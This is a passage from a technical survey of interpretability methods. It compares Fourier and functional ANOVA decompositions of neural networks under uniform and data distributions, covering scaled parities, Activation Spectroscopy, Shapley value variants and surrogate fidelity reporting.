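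Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, prove that this is unavoidable. Under their conditions, all components are orthogonal to each other only if the inputs are independent. They also give two conditions under which the hierarchical decomposition exists and is unique. No group of inputs may determine another group that it does not contain, and functions of different groups may not be too strongly correlated. (The exact condition is that a matrix of the strongest such correlations, after setting aside what the groups share, is positive definite.)

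One-hot codes violate the first condition because the value of any bit follows from the others. Il Idrissi and colleagues add that hierarchical orthogonality is a choice. A different rule could give a different decomposition under the same distribution.

### Parities divided by probabilities

Ferrere and colleagues found an explicit form of this decomposition for bits. They replace each parity with

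$$\psi_S(x) = \frac{\chi_S(x)}{2^{|S|}\,p_S(x_S)},$$

where $p_S(x_S)$ is the probability that the bits in $S$ take the values they have in $x$. Under the uniform distribution this probability is $2^{-|S|}$, and $\psi_S$ is the ordinary parity.

Dividing by the probability produces hierarchical orthogonality. Suppose we average $\psi_S$ times a function $g$ of only some of the bits in $S$. The average weights each combination of the bits in $S$ by its probability, which cancels the probability in the denominator. This leaves the sum of $\chi_S g$ over all combinations, divided by $2^{|S|}$, which is the average of $\chi_S g$ under the uniform distribution. It is zero because at least one bit of $S$ has no effect on $g$. For the two correlated bits, the formula gives $(x_1x_2 - \rho)/(1 - \rho^2)$, a multiple of the interaction found above.

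If every string has a positive probability, each function can be written as a weighted sum of these scaled parities in exactly one way. The weights are harder to compute than Fourier coefficients because the scaled parities are correlated. Finding them requires solving a system of linear equations for all the weights together, which is the same as a least-squares fit weighted by the data distribution.

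Real data rarely meet the condition, and when they don't, many sets of weights can give the same outputs on the data. To select one, Ferrere and colleagues add an Elastic Net penalty on the absolute and squared sizes of the weights, which also favours solutions with few terms. They call the approach a heuristic and say no canonical decomposition exists for this case.

They also state that hierarchical orthogonality still holds when some strings are impossible, but the cancellation above requires every combination of the bits in $S$ to occur. For example, two bits from the code for a colour can never both be +1, and summing over the three remaining combinations gives their scaled parity an average of $-1/4$ instead of 0. Single-bit terms still average to zero if constant bits have been dropped, but interactions in sparse data may contain effects that belong at lower degrees.

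Ferrere and colleagues trained models on six datasets and fitted surrogates limited to degree 1 or 2. The tree models were random forests for the two classification tasks and boosted trees for the rest.

| Dataset | Highest degree in the surrogate | $R^2$ for the tree model | $R^2$ for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entacmaea | 2 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| kr-vs-kp | 1 | 0.90 | not tested |
| SGEMM | 2 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
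| GB1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Mushrooms | 1 | 1.00 | not tested |
| avGFP | 1 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

These scores are for the full dataset, including the rows used to fit the surrogate. This matters little, since the baseline for random outputs is below 0.02 on every dataset. A larger concern is that the model was trained on most of these rows and may behave differently on new inputs.

The Entacmaea result also describes the spectrum under the uniform distribution, because that dataset contains every 13-bit string once. At least 93% of the network's nonconstant Fourier weight therefore lies at degrees 1 and 2. Such measurements are rare for networks trained on real data, and this one was possible only because the inputs are so short.

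For GB1, the surrogate leaves about a third of the network's variance unexplained. Since four amino acids determine each sequence, the unexplained part must come from interactions among three or four positions, except for whatever the penalty removed.

The two avGFP scores come from the same proteins and differ by 0.25. Single-letter effects describe the trees almost completely and the network much less well. The trees also predicted the measurements less accurately, scoring 0.59 against the network's 0.72. Ferrere and colleagues suggest that the trees had learned little beyond additive effects.

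### Categories and continuous inputs

Ferrere and colleagues (2026) avoid one-hot codes for categorical inputs. For a variable with $N$ categories, they use $N-1$ contrasts, each equal to +1 for one category, -1 for the last category and 0 for the others. They replace the scaled parities with products of contrasts, divided by the probability of the values involved. Because no variable is split into bits, the decomposition has no interactions between bits of the same code.

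For sparse data, this version replaces the penalty with a search. The algorithm goes through the terms in order, starting with the constant and the single-variable effects, and keeps a term only if the ones already kept cannot reproduce it on the data. This resembles the rule behind the min-degree interpolator, but here the researchers impose the preference for low-order terms on the explanation, so it is not evidence that the network is biased toward them.

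The search can discard a variable that the function depends on. In an artificial example, the function is the sign of $X_1 - X_2 + 0.5X_3$, each variable takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and $X_3$ always equals $X_2$ in the data. The algorithm assigns 78% of the variance to $X_1$, 11% to $X_2$, 11% to their interaction and nothing to $X_3$. If all three variables varied independently, $X_3$ alone would account for about 7% of the variance. The decomposition is correct for these data, but it does not show that the output changes when $X_3$ differs from $X_2$.

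Weighting by the data does not always lead to a simple explanation. Ferrere and colleagues applied the single-variable version to three large datasets:

- A Transformer that classifies poker hands had an $R^2$ of 0.003.
- A random forest for positions in the game Connect-4 had an $R^2$ of 0.45.
- A deep network for the video game Dota 2 had an $R^2$ of 0.36.

The poker score is unsurprising, because a pair or a flush depends on how the cards match. No single card says much about it.

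In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) extend the construction to continuous inputs by dividing products of polynomials by the density of the data. They tested it on six tabular datasets, including bike rentals and Californian house prices. For neural networks, surrogates with interactions between at most two variables reached an $R^2$ between 0.88 and 0.99.

Their theorem assumes that the density is above some fixed positive number at every point of a box. This is the continuous counterpart of requiring every string to be possible, and it excludes data confined to a thin surface, which is how researchers usually picture natural images. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, address this by converting an image into scores for concepts such as "beak", then decomposing the classifier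 as a function of those scores. The assumption is easier to defend for a short list of scores than for pixels, though some combinations of scores may still never occur when concepts are correlated.

### Activation Spectroscopy

Activation Spectroscopy, a method from Reing and colleagues, keeps ordinary parities and changes the function instead. It is usually applied inside a network, where each bit records whether a neuron in one layer is active, and the function is the network's output given that pattern. Reing and colleagues set the function to zero on patterns that don't occur in the data, because they argue that running a network on uniformly random patterns reveals almost nothing about its normal operation.

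On the four data strings in the five-bit example, $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_1x_2$ all equal the output, and $x_5$ is always +1. The zeros produce eight coefficients of 1/8, on $x_3$, $x_4$, $x_3x_5$, $x_4x_5$, $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2x_5$, $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ and the product of all five bits. Only the first two of these terms have degree 1.

| Extension | Nonzero coefficients | Weight at degree 1 | Weight at degree 2 | Weight at degrees 3 to 5 |
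|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| $(x_3 + x_4)/2$, the min-degree interpolator | 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Zero off the data | 8 | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

All four functions agree on the data. Reing and colleagues defend setting off-data outputs to zero as a neutral choice, similar to maximising uncertainty about them. By Parseval's identity, this gives the smallest possible total weight. But minimising total weight treats all degrees alike, and the zero extension has an average degree of 2.5, half the number of bits. A reader who took its spectrum at face value would conclude that the network relies on high-degree interactions.

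Reing and colleagues modify the Goldreich-Levin algorithm, a standard search for large Fourier coefficients, to deal with the extra coefficients. The original algorithm builds sets of bits one bit at a time, estimates the total squared weight of all parities that extend a set, and abandons the set if the total is too small. The modified version also rejects a new bit if it correlates in the data with any parity of the bits already in the set.

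In the five-bit example, the filter rejects $x_5$ everywhere because it is constant. It also rejects $x_3$ and $x_4$ as additions to $x_1x_2$. This removes the high-degree terms but leaves $x_3$, $x_4$ and the interaction $x_1x_2$ as three descriptions of the same outputs. The data do not determine which one the network uses.

In the synthetic tests, Reing and colleagues implemented a function of four bits with a known spectrum in two networks, one with weights set by hand and one trained. They converted the coefficients found by their method into an influence for each bit and measured the distance from the true influences. They compared their method with eight standard attribution methods, which score the importance of each input.

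| Setting | Activation Spectroscopy | Best attribution method | Worst attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights set by hand | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Trained network | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Constant bit added | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 96 random bits added, 1,000 samples | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 96 random bits added, 50 samples | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The comparison favours Activation Spectroscopy, because influence is a sum of squared Fourier coefficients and the other methods were not designed to estimate it. Every attribution method rated the constant bit as important, often as the most important, which Reing and colleagues regard as a bias. In the data, the bit carries no information about the output. But a network can use a constant input as a fixed offset, and its output may then change if that input changes. In that case, a method that rates the bit as important describes the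 network correctly.

On black-and-white MNIST digits, the method selected pixels that fit the task. To tell 0 from 8, it selected the pixels of the inner bar, and to tell 7 from 1, those of the top bar and the slant of the 7. With all ten digits, it selected pixels around each digit's outline. Two attribution methods gave largely similar results for the two-digit and ten-digit tasks. The evidence is visual and includes no fidelity score for the selected parities.

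Reing and colleagues also examined the hidden layers of MNIST networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. With more dropout, the method returned smaller sets of neurons and found more neurons that duplicated them. Both results make sense, since dropout trains the network to work without any particular neuron.

The last experiment used RoBERTa, a Transformer for text, trained to recognise emotions in online comments. The method found sets of up to four neurons in one layer. Reing and colleagues altered these neurons while the model processed 6,400 sentences, setting active neurons to 0 and inactive ones to their average value. Changing at least one of the sets altered the predicted emotion 32.4% of the time.

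That number is hard to judge without the rate for random sets of the same size. Altering a whole set gave a different result from altering its neurons one by one in only 0.96% of cases, so there is little evidence that the neurons act jointly. The test, which is meant to confirm the search's results, also forces the layer into patterns that ordinary sentences may never produce, so it depends on off-data behaviour that the search ignores.

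### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued about the same choice for Shapley values. Calculating them requires the model's output when only some inputs are known. The interventional version fills in the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, which can create combinations that never occur. The conditional version fills them in with values that occur with the known inputs in the data.

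The taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the conditional version confuses association with causation and recommended the interventional version for almost all uses. Aas, Jullum and Løland objected that the interventional version tests the model at points that don't occur in the data, which can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated inputs. A later proposal keeps the interventional version but fills in the unknown inputs only with combinations that occur in the data.

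*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) shows, with two applications to real datasets, that neither version is right in general. Interventional values are true to the model in that they credit only the features the model uses (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026), while conditional values are true to the data because they account for the correlations among the inputs.

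Suppose a network outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, where each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability and their correlation is 0.9. When both inputs are +1, the interventional Shapley values are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. In the conditional version, the expected output given only $x_2$ is 0.9, so $x_2$ contributes 0.9 when it is revealed first and 0 when it is revealed after $x_1$. Averaging these gives $x_2$ a score of 0.45, which leaves 0.55 for $x_1$. The conditional scores might help someone choose which input to measure, but they would mislead someone looking for a bug in the network.

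Generalized functional ANOVA uses the data distribution, but it can still identify which inputs a network uses, as long as the relevant inputs sometimes vary separately. For this network it gives a single component, $x_1$, and nothing for $x_2$, because the bits disagree on 5% of inputs, which is enough to show that the output follows $x_1$. If the bits always agreed, the data would no longer favour $x_1$ over $x_2$, and the choice would depend on a penalty or a search order.

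The choice may also matter less for some questions than for others. Ferrere and colleagues found that their importance rankings for tree models were very close to those from TreeSHAP, a standard method for computing Shapley values, on all six datasets, even though the inputs were dependent. However, rankings of the ten most important inputs do not measure high-degree interactions, where uniform and on-data spectra can differ most.

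### The case for each distribution

The uniform distribution has mathematical advantages that no correlated distribution has. Every function has exactly one expansion, and its terms are orthogonal. The formulas for influence and surrogate error, and the search algorithms of earlier sections, depend on these properties.

The uniform spectrum also requires no knowledge of the data, so two researchers given only the same trained network will get the same answer. To compute a spectrum under the data distribution, they would first have to agree on what that distribution is. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) notes that analysts in environmental and climate science are often unable to settle on one distribution for their inputs, and the decomposition is unique only after they do. Lengerich and colleagues consider the true data distribution the correct one, but call estimating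 it from limited data a fundamental challenge. They use three substitutes, including the uniform distribution.

Ferrere and colleagues answer that the network was also trained only on the training rows, not the true distribution, so they think it reasonable to decompose the network under the distribution of those rows. This justifies the choice for describing what the network had to fit in training, but is less convincing for predicting the network's outputs on new inputs, which may come from a different source.

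The best practical reason to look beyond the data is that the network may receive unusual inputs. Users mistype words, sensors fail, and attackers choose inputs that no dataset contains. A decomposition based only on the training rows can miss a dependence that such inputs would expose, as it did with $X_3$. The uniform distribution covers these inputs in principle, but for inputs of any realistic size, a uniform sample will contain nothing like them. A photograph with a dead pixel, for example, is far closer to the data than to random noise.

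For unusual inputs of a known kind, a distribution built around them would be better than either the uniform distribution or the data distribution. One could switch off random pixels in real images, replace a few words in real texts, or separate two inputs that normally vary together. The uniform distribution is the natural choice when the cube is small enough to search completely, as with Entacmaea, or when the question is about the whole function rather than how the network is used. For explaining a network's answers to real inputs, the case for the data distribution is stronger, even though using it means giving up the unique orthogonal expansion.

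### Reporting both fidelities

Researchers can score a surrogate under more than one distribution. For the AND of two bits, the best surrogate without an interaction is $c + x_1/4 + x_2/4$, where $c$ is 0.25 under the uniform distribution and 0.475 under data with $\rho = 0.9$.

| Surrogate fitted to | Uniform fidelity | On-data fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform inputs | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Data with $\rho = 0.9$ | 0.40 | 0.95 |

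Together, the four numbers show that the interaction exists and that most of its effect on the data is a shift in the constant. A researcher who reported only the 0.95 could conclude that the function is nearly additive, while the 0.67 alone would indicate a substantial interaction without showing that it hardly matters on the data.

Larger gaps would point to the failures described earlier. A surrogate that scores well on uniform inputs but badly on held-out data should not be used to explain the network's answers to real inputs. A surrogate with the opposite result may still explain those answers, but its terms do not describe the function the network computes elsewhere. Two networks trained from different random starting weights could have similar scores on the data but very different scores on uniform inputs, which would suggest that the data did not determine how the networks behave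 elsewhere.

High scores on both distributions would be stronger evidence than a high score on only one, but the surrogate could still fail on unusual inputs that neither sample contains. $R^2$ should be reported with the raw error, because it divides that error by a variance that can be tiny on one of the two distributions.

For most networks the extra measurement takes little compute, because it needs only the network's outputs on a few thousand random strings and a few thousand held-out rows. For the chess dataset kr-vs-kp, the model is a forest of shallow trees, so anyone with the trained model could calculate the uniform fidelity of its single-bit surrogate exactly, without sampling random strings.
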